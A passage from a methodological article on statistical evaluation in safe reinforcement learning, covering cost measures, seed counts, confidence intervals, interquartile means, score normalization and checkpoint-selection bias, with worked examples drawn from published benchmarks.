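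Trimming can also distort return, for example by removing runs that failed to learn. But researchers often want to know the return of a typical run, and extreme returns can lie on either side of the average, so their removal may partly cancel out. Costs have a floor at zero and often a long upper tail, so trimming mostly removes high values and makes a method look safer. The CMDP also limits the average over all episodes, including the rare ones, and a trimmed average estimates a different quantity. (The interquartile mean has the same problem when researchers apply it to cost, since it drops the least safe quarter of runs.)

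The OmniSafe developers conclude from the filtered plots that P3O is more conservative than PPO-Lagrangian, with smaller swings in its violations. Tomilin and colleagues found the opposite on CRAX. The tasks, settings and training lengths differ, so the filter may not be the cause of the disagreement. But P3O can have extreme costs in OmniSafe too. Ji and colleagues report a cost of 65.84 ± 195.76 on SafetyPointGoal2, which means at least one score was above 500. Plotting every episode, on a logarithmic axis if necessary, would show whether such cases affect the comparison.

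### Which measure supports which claim

A paper does not need to report every measure above. Average final cost is enough if training takes place in simulation and the paper claims only to solve the CMDP, but a paper about learning on physical robots also needs to report a measure of violations during training. The table lists the evidence required for each common safety claim.

| Claim | Measure | Details to state |
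|---|---|---|
| The final policy meets the average cost limit | Average final cost over all episodes, with an interval | Cost limit; share of episodes that ended early |
| Training caused little harm | Total cost or cost rate | Number of training steps |
| Policies stayed within the limit during training | Cumulative violation | Cost limit; number of training steps |
| Even the worst episodes are mild | CVaR | α, fixed in advance; number of episodes |
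| Unsafe stretches are short | EMCC, with average cost | Episodes per rollout, equal for all methods |
| The policy never violates the constraint | Share of safe episodes and largest violation, or a proof | Number of policies and episodes; assumptions of any proof |

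## How many training runs a comparison needs

All these measures vary between training runs, even when the code, task and hyperparameters stay the same. The number of runs needed to separate a method's performance from luck depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

### Why identical code gives different policies

Training uses random numbers to set the neural network's initial weights, to choose actions and often to set up each episode. Unlike supervised learning, where every run can use the same data, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own, so early luck affects what it observes later and small differences can grow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the runs of one algorithm to individual rats of one subspecies, which differ at birth and then have different experiences.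 Even reusing a seed may not reproduce a run exactly, because full determinism is often impractical on graphics processors (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026).

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, an early warning about relying on too few runs, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the standard algorithm TRPO ten times with identical settings, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. But ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split doesn't show how often this happens.

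In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a false difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from a set of 42 runs and tested for a difference at the 5% significance level. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals did so about 10% of the time.

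### More episodes do not replace more runs

A measured cost has two sources of error: the trained policies differ from one another, and each policy's episodes differ. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of true cost between policies and σ_ep the standard deviation between one policy's episodes. With n runs and m evaluation episodes per run, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}}.$$

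Only the second term shrinks when m increases. The table uses invented values of 3 for σ_run and 20 for σ_ep.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 128 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 128 | 0.78 |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error more than collecting ten times as many episodes from each run. Treating the 1,280 episodes from ten runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.57, about half the correct value. This estimate is too low because episodes from the same policy share that policy's strengths and weaknesses.

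### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and the seven safe methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, 1,280 runs in total. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, which is the distance from the average to either end, as a percentage of the average. They then averaged this percentage over the eight methods and over return and cost.

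Across the tasks, the half-width was about 90% at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. At ten seeds it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The paper's main text gives the 30% figure for the hardest tasks at 20 seeds, while the appendix gives it at ten. Some of these percentages may look large because the average is close to zero, as with FOCOPS, which has a return of only 0.4 on Spider Lift.

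On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. If scores were normally distributed, this would happen about one time in 30 for a single method and measure, and less often for an average over eight methods. It happened on two of eight tasks, which suggests that the scores are not normally distributed. Occasional failures to learn, which Tomilin and colleagues report on the hardest tasks, would produce this pattern.

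In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, fail badly on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. Ten runs therefore have a 60% chance of including no failure, in which case the average looks too high and the spread too small. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The CRAX results show how much a three-seed average can mislead. With the same settings and training length, P3O's return on Reacher Reach was 31.4 over three seeds and 98.6 over ten. PPO with the PID multiplier had returns of 67.9 and 89.4, so it scored higher than P3O with three seeds but lower with ten. Chance may not be the only cause, since all five methods that appear in both experiments scored higher in the ten-seed one. On Point Goal, no method's return changed by more than 1.

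### Are five seeds enough?

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the gains after five seeds are small. The t-interval formula gives a more precise answer. The table shows the interval's half-width in units of the sample standard deviation s, for a cost with s = 3, and for a score whose s is 17.7% of its average, which matches the CRAX figure at five seeds.

| Runs | Half-width, in units of s | Half-width for cost, s = 3 | Half-width as % of average, s = 17.7% |
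|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 7.5 | 44 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 8 |

Much of the early improvement comes from the t multiplier, which falls from 12.7 at two runs to 2.8 at five because two runs provide little information about s. Later gains are smaller than the fall from 90% to 22%, but still substantial. Going from five runs to ten cuts the interval by 42%, and going from five to 20 cuts it by 62%.

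The number of training runs a comparison needs depends on the claim. Five seeds may be enough when one method earns twice as much return as another, but they are too few to establish a 10% difference. They are also too few to show whether a method meets the cost limit when its cost is within a few units of that limit, as it is for many safe methods.

### Detecting a difference in return

The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two methods whose runs have the same standard deviation s, the number of seeds per method needed to detect a difference Δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

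$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 + 1.$$

Detecting a difference half as large therefore requires about four times as many seeds. The next table applies this to three values of s inferred from the CRAX half-widths, with a small-sample correction where needed. These values of s are rough because the published half-widths mix return with cost.

| Type of task | s, as % of average return | Seeds per method, 20% difference | Seeds per method, 10% difference |
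|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (±5% at ten seeds) | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Average (±22% at five seeds) | 17.7 | 14 | 51 |
| Hardest (±30% at ten seeds) | 42 | 71 | about 280 |

Ten seeds are enough to detect a 10% difference on an easy task, but not on an average one. On a hard task, they are still enough to detect large differences. For example, FOCOPS has a return of 64.3 on Point Push, and PPO-Lagrangian has 26.6. If s is 42% of each method's average return, detecting this difference takes about seven seeds per method.

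To claim that a method beats all seven other methods, a researcher has to make seven comparisons, each of which could give a false positive. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this, and the simplest way is to divide the 5% significance level by seven. This raises the number of seeds needed on the average task from 51 to about 80.

These calculations need an estimate of s, usually from a small pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds for the pilot, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small samples tend to underestimate s. In one of their examples, researchers with an unlucky five-run pilot would plan for seven seeds when they need 17. Even with ten pilot runs, a calculated requirement of 20 seeds is compatible with a true requirement of 10 to 67.

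### Showing that a cost is below the limit

A claim of safety compares one method with a fixed number, so only one set of runs adds noise. Suppose a method counts as safe only if its whole 95% interval is at or below the limit d, and its true cost is μ. The number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{d-\mu}\right)^2 + 2.$$

With d = 25 and s = 3, the requirements are:

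| True cost | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6 |
| 23 | 20 |
| 24 | 73 |
| 24.9 | about 7,100 |

If PPO-Lagrangian's true cost on Point Goal were its measured 24.9, no realistic experiment with this much variation could show that it was safe. If the test allowed costs up to 5% above the limit, 48 seeds would be enough for a method with a true cost of exactly 25.

The variation between runs matters as much as the distance from the limit. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.56 for gradient-ascent runs on SafetyPointGoal1 and 8.39 for PID runs on SafetyPointButton1. To show that a true cost of 24 is under the limit, the first would need five seeds and the second about 550. A method with consistent runs is therefore much easier to certify, a practical advantage that its average cost doesn't show.

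### Comparing differences and pairing seeds

Readers often compare methods by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, but this check can miss a clear difference. Intervals that don't overlap do show that the methods differ. On Point Goal, the rough ±5% intervals for return are 35.3 to 39.1 for FOCOPS and 32.6 to 36.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. These overlap, yet the interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 5.2, which excludes zero. Papers should report the interval for the difference, because it also shows how large the advantage could be.

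Pairing can narrow this interval. The researcher trains both methods with the same seeds, subtracts the scores seed by seed and computes an interval from the differences. If a seed gives both methods a difficult starting position, the subtraction removes some of that shared effect. When the paired scores have correlation ρ, the required number of seeds is roughly proportional to 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 51 seeds in the earlier example to 27.

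Two agents run with the same seed can still start in different positions. Patterson and colleagues describe this happening when the agents have neural networks of different sizes and a single random number generator, because the larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights. Separate generators for the agent and the environment avoid this. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a similar design, with 50 seeds shared by every variant and a separate random stream for the initial network weights.

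*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) instead treats runs as unpaired between algorithms. This is reasonable if the agents' experiences diverge so quickly that sharing a seed has little effect. If the paired scores are uncorrelated, pairing widens the interval by about 20% at five seeds and 3% at 20, because it leaves fewer independent values from which to estimate the spread. Researchers can publish the scores for each seed so that readers can check the correlation. Pairing doesn't help to show that a cost is below the limit, since the limit doesn't vary with the seed.

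### Choosing what the error bars show

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) notes that a paper may report both a standard deviation and a confidence interval, since they measure different things. Its interval formula uses a multiplier of 1.96, which is suitable only for large samples. If scores are normally distributed, this interval contains the true average 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five, rather than the intended 95%. A bar of one standard error, which Henderson and colleagues used with five runs, contains it only 63% of the time.

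Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for readers who care more about single runs than the average. These intervals cover a chosen share of runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. For cost, only the upper end matters, and a simple version needs no assumption about the distribution. After 29 runs, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will have a cost no higher than the highest one observed.

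### t-intervals or the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming that scores are normal. For a single task with n runs, the usual version works as follows:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n results, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average of the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages.

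Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, and the t-interval when the scores look roughly normal. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Most safe reinforcement learning papers use ten seeds or fewer, and for them the recommendation from Colas and colleagues is better supported.

With three runs, the 95% bootstrap interval extends from the lowest score to the highest. If the distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With five runs, the bootstrap interval is typically more than a third narrower than the t-interval because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the sample standard deviation, s.

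With at least 20 to 30 runs, the bootstrap is a good option for skewed scores. In the PuddleWorld example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, but neither the bootstrap nor the t-interval was reliable with ten runs that included no failures. Resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. Pooling runs from several tasks can narrow an interval, but the interval then estimates performance across the tasks, not on any one of them. For a single task with few seeds, a t-interval alongside a plot of every run is safer.

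## Interval estimates across many tasks

Most benchmark papers average each method's results over all tasks into one score. An interval for that overall score can draw on every run in the benchmark, so it needs fewer runs per task than an interval for a single task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) provides a toolkit for computing such intervals. The toolkit is designed for one outcome, the return, so safe reinforcement learning researchers have to adapt it to report both return and safety.

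### How far published averages were off

The main test case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Researchers usually reported a method's median score over the games, most often from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published methods 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what results researchers could have reported from that many runs.

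The published medians were often far above or below the value a method would reach on average, and two methods, DER and OTR, may have been ranked in the wrong order. The expected median also depended on the number of runs. For the method SPR, it changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival. Medians from papers with different numbers of runs were therefore not comparable even on average. Reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game, which few projects can manage.

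On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most methods also did not consistently rank above the methods they were claimed to improve on.

### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

A mean over tasks can depend on one or two tasks with very high scores. A median avoids this but discards most of the information, since a method could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing the median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a compromise, the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs per game, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. For SPR, the expected IQM differed by only 0.006 between three runs and 100 runs, while the expected median differed by 0.05.

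The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap. With M tasks and N runs per task, it works as follows:

1. For each task separately, draw N of its runs at random, with replacement.
2. Pool the M × N drawn scores and calculate the IQM or another statistic.
3. Repeat this many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000) and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

"Stratified" means every task contributes exactly N runs to each resample. Otherwise some resamples would contain too many runs from easy tasks, and the interval would reflect differences in task difficulty as well as randomness in training. To compare two methods, researchers calculate the statistic for both in each resample and take percentiles of the difference.

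The resulting interval applies only to the tasks in the benchmark. Resampling the tasks as well helps estimate how a method might do on a different set of similar tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues did this on 55 Atari games, the intervals became much wider.

### Three runs give intervals that are too narrow

To check the intervals, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times per game and treated the result as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets from these runs, computed a 95% interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. With ten runs per game, close to 95% of the intervals for the median and the IQM did, and the paper's appendix suggests that five to ten runs are enough. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even 30 were too few. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow even after pooling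 all 26 games.

Pooling more tasks reduces random error but does not correct the bootstrap's underestimate of variance, which is proportionally the same on every task. The bootstrap measures how far runs lie from their sample average, which is always closer to them than the true average is. For a mean, with N runs per task, this makes the estimated variance too small by a factor of (N − 1)/N. Even with a very large number of tasks, a nominal 95% interval for the mean would contain the true value only about 89% of the time with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. For a mean, multiplying the interval's width by √(N/(N − 1)) corrects the error and widens the interval by 22% with three runs and 5% with ten.

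### Profiles, probability of improvement and the optimality gap

A performance profile plots every run instead of one summary. If x_{m,n} is the score of run n on task m, the profile gives the share of runs that score above each threshold τ:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

For return, a higher curve is better. If two curves cross, neither method is better at every threshold. One extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/(MN), so outliers are visible but don't dominate it.

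Profiles also work well for cost if researchers first divide each cost by its limit. A lower curve is then better. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of runs that exceeded the limit, and the part to the right of 1 shows by how much.

The probability of improvement estimates how often a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. It is the share of wins when every run of X is compared with every run of Y on the same task, averaged over tasks, with a tie counting as half a win. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, Agarwal and colleagues found that many claimed improvements had a probability of only 50–70%, and one had a probability of 40–50%. The measure doesn't reflect the size of a difference, so a method that improves every run by 1% can score as well as one that doubles every return.

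The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score γ, usually 1:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\, 0).$$

Scores above the target earn no extra credit, so success on an easy task cannot make up for failure on a hard one. This is useful for cost too. If C_m is a method's average cost on task m and d_m is the limit, the average excess over the limit is

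$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max\left(\frac{C_m}{d_m} - 1,\; 0\right).$$

An excess of 0.1 means that violations averaged 10% of the limit across the benchmark. Slack on one task does not cancel a violation on another. But the estimate is biased upwards near the limit. A method whose true cost is exactly at the limit on every task will still have a positive measured excess, because the excess includes only measurement errors that put the cost above the limit.

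### Normalizing scores before pooling

The Safety-Gymnasium results of Ji and colleagues include returns of several thousand on running tasks and below 1 on pushing tasks. Researchers have to put such scores on a common scale before they pool them. Ji and colleagues divide by plain PPO's return, which can inflate other methods' scores on tasks where PPO does badly. On PointPush1, where a small robot pushes a box, PPO's return is only 0.82. RCPO, another method that uses a Lagrange multiplier, has a return of 4.35, or 5.30 after normalization. That score makes up about a third of RCPO's total normalized return over the 20 navigation tasks in the main results.

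The table shows the overall return of three methods on those 20 tasks, recomputed from the published scores in five ways.

| Overall return on 20 navigation tasks | RCPO | CPO | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, divided by PPO's return | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| The same, without PointPush1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mean, divided by PPO's return and capped at 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Mean, divided by the best return of any method | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
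| IQM of task scores, divided by PPO's return | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

RCPO ranks first in the top row and last in all the others. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but RCPO's lead in the top row clearly depends on one task and one weak reference score. Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem on Procgen, where dividing by PPO's score let a few tasks dominate the mean.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 72 test suites, divides both return and cost by the scores of TRPO, the algorithm underlying all its safe methods. It caps normalized return at 1, which limits the influence of a single task but also makes a method that earns more than TRPO look equal to it.

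When some returns are negative, Zhao and colleagues first shift all returns up by an amount based on the lowest return in the experiment. This makes a method's score depend on which other methods are included. For example, if TRPO has a return of 10 and method A has 4, A scores 4/10, or 0.40. Adding a method with a return of −5 and shifting every return up by 5 changes A's score to 9/15, or 0.60.

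Dividing return by a single reference score makes sense only if zero is a meaningful baseline, but a task designer could add a constant to every reward without changing which policy is best. Using two reference points is safer, as in Atari benchmarks that assign 0 to a random agent and 1 to an average human. For safe reinforcement learning, 0 could be the return of a random policy and 1 the return of a well-trained agent that ignores cost. Researchers would need to fix both values in advance and publish the raw returns.

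Cost is easier to normalize because zero means no unsafe events and the limit is a natural unit. A cost divided by its limit has the same meaning on every task, whereas a cost divided by an unsafe agent's cost shows only how much a method improved on that agent. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, a policy at the limit would have 76% of PPO's cost on DoggoPush1 but 3% on HumanoidVelocity. Costs in GUARD can't be divided by the limit, because Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero on every task.

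### The interquartile mean hides unsafe runs

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and eight of ten runs have a cost of 20 while the other two have a cost of 200. The mean is 56, more than twice the limit. The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest runs and averages the other six, which gives 20, within the limit.

With few runs, a careful reader could notice the problem from a bootstrap interval. Some resamples contain the unsafe runs four or five times, so the interval for the IQM extends from 20 to 110. With a thousand runs, of which a fifth had a cost of 200, practically every resample would have an IQM of exactly 20. The interval would then no longer reveal the problem, because it would show only how precisely the IQM was estimated, and the IQM leaves out the unsafe runs.

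Safe reinforcement learning papers have started to use the toolkit. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes itself as the first project to include statistical uncertainty when testing safe agents after training. Earlier papers had error bars on their training curves, so the claim presumably concerns final results. Two papers from 2026 apply the IQM to safety as well as performance.

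Yun and colleagues report both the overall share of safe episodes and the interquartile mean (IQM) over ten seeds, with 95% intervals for the IQM. On their quadrotor task, CPO was safe in 70.0% of episodes, but the IQM of the ten runs' safety rates is 83.3%. On the lane task, SAC-Lag was safe in 30.0% of episodes, and its IQM is 16.7%. These are exactly the numbers that would result if every run were either always safe or never safe. With seven safe runs and three unsafe ones, dropping two from each end leaves five safe runs out of six, so the IQM exaggerates whichever outcome is more common.

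In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) introduce two methods, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, which give an agent less credit for future reward after each violation. They pool results from eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, and conclude from the pooled IQMs that VT-MPO has the best overall balance of return and violations. The next table summarizes the published costs on the eight tasks in four ways. The cost limit is 25. C-TRPO is an earlier method related to CPO.

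| Method | Tasks over the limit | IQM of cost | Mean cost | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-MPO | 2 | 5.9 | 48.3 | 1.56 |
| AS-SAC | 3 | 21.0 | 59.5 | 1.87 |
| CPO | 2 | 19.7 | 22.2 | 0.12 |
| C-TRPO | 3 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 0.06 |

VT-MPO looks far safer than the other methods by IQM, but its mean cost is nearly twice the limit. It broke the limit on two of the eight tasks, with costs of 303 on CarButton and 59.6 on PointGoal. Those tasks make up exactly a quarter of the runs, the same share that the IQM trims from the high end, so the pooled IQM leaves them out almost entirely. CPO also broke the limit on these two tasks, but only moderately, with costs of 41.0 and 32.8. Milosevic and colleagues list the result for each task and acknowledge that VT-MPO and AS-SAC failed on these two. VT-MPO also earned more return than CPO on most tasks, so it may still be the better choice for someone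 who doesn't need those two, though the pooled cost alone does not support that judgement.

### Which statistic suits which outcome

The IQM summarizes typical return reasonably well, especially when a few normalized scores are extreme. But it hides failures, so a method that learns nothing in a fifth of its runs can have the same IQM as one that always learns. Papers should therefore report the mean return beside it, particularly since the CMDP's objective is an average over all episodes.

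For cost, the mean on each task is the right statistic because the constraint applies to the mean. Its interval may be very wide when a few runs are extreme. In the example with eight runs at 20 and two at 200, the t-interval is about 2 to 110, so ten runs aren't enough to tell whether the method is safe. Reporting this wide interval is better than confidently reporting a cost of 20. Across tasks, the number of tasks over the limit and the average excess are more informative than any pooled average, because a very safe task can't offset an unsafe one. Claims about the worst episodes still need a tail measure such as CVaR.

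### Resampling return and cost together

Separate intervals for return and cost don't show how the two are related. Runs in which the agent takes more risks often have both higher return and higher cost. When they do, the resamples in which a method has its highest return also tend to be the ones in which it exceeds the cost limit.

Suppose a method's measured cost is exactly at the limit and its measured return equals a rival's. About half of all resamples put it under the limit and half put it ahead on return. If its cost and its lead in return have correlation ρ and are roughly normal, the share of resamples in which it is both safe and better is

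$$P(\text{safe and better}) = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

This is 25% with no correlation and 10% with a correlation of 0.8. Resampling returns and costs separately would remove the correlation and give 25% in both cases.

The remedy is to resample whole runs:

1. For each method and task, draw N runs with replacement and keep each run's return and cost together. If the methods share seeds, draw the same seeds for all of them.
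2. Calculate each method's average return and average cost on each task.
3. Apply the benchmark's rule, for example that the highest return among the methods within the limit wins.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each method wins or meets the limit.

This procedure estimates the uncertainty in summary columns such as "Wins" and "Safe%" in CRAX. Agarwal and colleagues used a similar procedure, for return alone, to estimate how likely each method was to take each rank on the DeepMind Control Suite.

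For a single task, a scatter plot of the resampled averages with an ellipse around 95% of the points is also helpful. Separate 95% intervals for return and cost form a rectangle, which contains both true values only about 90% of the time if the two are uncorrelated. If they are strongly correlated, the rectangle also includes combinations that are unlikely given the data, such as high return with low cost.

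The easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task shows how much a joint analysis can change the result. FOCOPS had the higher return there, but PPO-Lagrangian was the published winner because FOCOPS was just over the limit. A proper bootstrap would need the scores of individual runs, but the rough ±5% intervals and a normal approximation give an estimate. If only these two methods were compared, FOCOPS would win about 43% of repeated experiments and PPO-Lagrangian about 33%, and both would break the limit in the remaining 24%.

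## Choosing which checkpoint to report

Every statistic so far uses one return and one cost per training run, but a run produces many policies. A researcher who saves a checkpoint every 20,000 steps of a 500,000-step run has 25 policies to choose from, and some may exceed the cost limit while others stay within it. The table lists common rules for choosing among them.

| What the researcher reports | What it estimates |
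|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | The policy that a fixed amount of training produces |
| Average over the last part of training | A late checkpoint picked at random |
| Checkpoint with the highest return | The best policy in the run, plus luck in measuring return |
| Highest return among checkpoints that met the limit | The best safe policy in the run, plus luck in measuring return and cost |
| Training episodes, with no separate evaluation | The mixture of policies that acted late in training, including their exploration |

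Reporting the last checkpoint leaves the researcher nothing to choose, provided the length of training was fixed in advance. However, a run whose cost fluctuates around the limit may happen to end when the cost is above it.

Averaging over late checkpoints smooths out these swings, but the result may not describe any single policy. Four checkpoints with a cost of 20 and one with a cost of 40 average 24, which is within a limit of 25. An agent that picked one of the five at random before each episode would have that expected cost, so it would satisfy the CMDP's constraint. But someone who picks one checkpoint at random and deploys only that one has a one in five chance of getting the unsafe one.

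### Final policies and late averages can disagree

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) reports results for the final policy, evaluated over 40 episodes, and results averaged over the last five checkpoints, with ten episodes each. Its method, H-CVPO, trains agents that choose a mode, such as accelerating or turning, and how strongly to apply it. The experiments cover four tasks at three cost limits, with three seeds.

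H-CVPO meets the limit in 10 of the 12 settings with its final policy and in 9 with the late average. In three settings, whether it meets the limit depends on which of the two is reported. The table shows the costs for those three settings, with standard deviations over the three runs.

| Task and cost limit | Final policy | Last five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| HardMove, 1.5 | 2.17 ± 3.32 | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
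| Sliding, 1.0 | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 3.21 ± 4.35 |
| Parking, 1.5 | 0.85 ± 0.28 | 2.88 ± 3.24 |

Counting the three baseline methods, eight of 48 verdicts change between the final policies and the late average. Some winners also change, if the winner is the method with the highest return within the limit. On Parking with a limit of 1.5, H-CVPO wins on final policies with a return of 38.8. On the late average it exceeds the limit, and a Lagrangian baseline wins with a return of −27.4.

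Fluctuations during training explain only part of the difference between the two sets of results, because they also use different evaluation episodes, as Yan points out. With three seeds, one unusual run can also decide whether a method counts as feasible. Yan judges every method's feasibility by its final policy. On Parking with a limit of 1.0, H-CVPO therefore narrowly fails with a final cost of 1.06, although several earlier checkpoints had met the limit.

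### Training episodes as a substitute for evaluation

Using training episodes avoids a separate evaluation, but it measures something slightly different, because the policy is still changing and the agent usually adds randomness to its actions to explore. Many evaluations, including Yan's, switch that randomness off. A Lagrangian method steers the cost of its training episodes towards the limit, so the cost without exploration may settle above or below that limit.

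Sootla and colleagues used both approaches in their Sauté RL paper. For their main results, they saved policies and evaluated each one on 100 episodes. When they compared their method with PID-Lagrangian, they used training data because Stooke and colleagues had done so, and they did the same for the other baselines. That keeps the comparison fair, but its numbers aren't directly comparable to the main results.

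### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Suppose a run has K equally good checkpoints, and evaluation adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each score. The highest of the K errors is below zσ only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(z)^K. Its expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, K\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz = m_K\, \sigma,$$

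where φ is the standard normal density. The multiplier m_K is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. The best of 20 identical policies thus looks almost two standard deviations better than it is.

Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so some of the gain from selection is genuine. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the selected checkpoint's measured lead over the average checkpoint is about m_K√(τ² + σ²), and a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is luck. When τ and σ are equal, half the lead disappears on re-evaluation.

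More seeds do not remove this bias. Each run's score is too high by about the same amount, so the average over runs is too, and extra runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. (The same bias affects a search over hyperparameters and a return-cost front built from the best points.)

### How an unsafe run passes

Suppose that every checkpoint in a run has a true cost of 26, the limit is 25, and evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 3. A single checkpoint passes with probability Φ(−1/3), or 0.37. The probability that at least one of K passes is

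$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^K,$$

which is 90% for five checkpoints and more than 99.9% for 20. A researcher who reports the highest return among the checkpoints that passed will almost always have one to report, and the unsafe run will count as safe.

The reported cost may even look comfortably safe. If the noise in return is unrelated to the noise in cost, the reported cost averages 22.9, and with ten such runs the 95% interval would be roughly 21.8 to 24.1. Requiring the whole interval to be below the limit offers no protection, because the interval is valid only if the scores were not selected for being low.

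Longer evaluations help, but the benefit grows slowly with length. In the next table, the true cost is still 26, and the cost of a single episode is assumed to have a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example.

| Episodes per checkpoint | Noise in measured cost | One checkpoint passes | At least one of 5 passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 44% | 94% | over 99.9% |
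| 44 | 3.0 | 37% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 1.8 | 29% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 6% | 25% | 69% |

The rule also favours methods that are trained for longer or have checkpoints saved more often, because they get more chances to pass. Unstable methods benefit too, since a cost that swings between 15 and 35 will produce feasible checkpoints even if the final policy often fails.

### A measured effect from language models

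*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how large the effect of checkpoint selection can be in another domain. It compares reinforcement learning methods for training language models on mathematics and programming problems. It covers 24 combinations of model, subject and method, and validates every 20 training steps, so a typical run has about 12 to 36 checkpoints to choose from. The main results use the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks.

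The researchers recomputed the results under two other rules. Letting each benchmark use its own best checkpoint raised the average score by 0.52 percentage points. Compared with stopping every method at the same fixed step, it raised scores by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 points for the new methods. The largest leads over the baselines remained under all three rules, but several leads of less than a point did not. A 1.1-point lead between two of the new methods also disappeared at the fixed step.

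These gains reflect both real differences between checkpoints and luck, because the selection and the reported scores came from the same validations. The gains would not be the same size on robot tasks, where the noise and scale of the scores differ. Still, a shift of nearly two points is larger than many of the differences the study set out to measure.

### Selecting on one set of episodes and reporting on another

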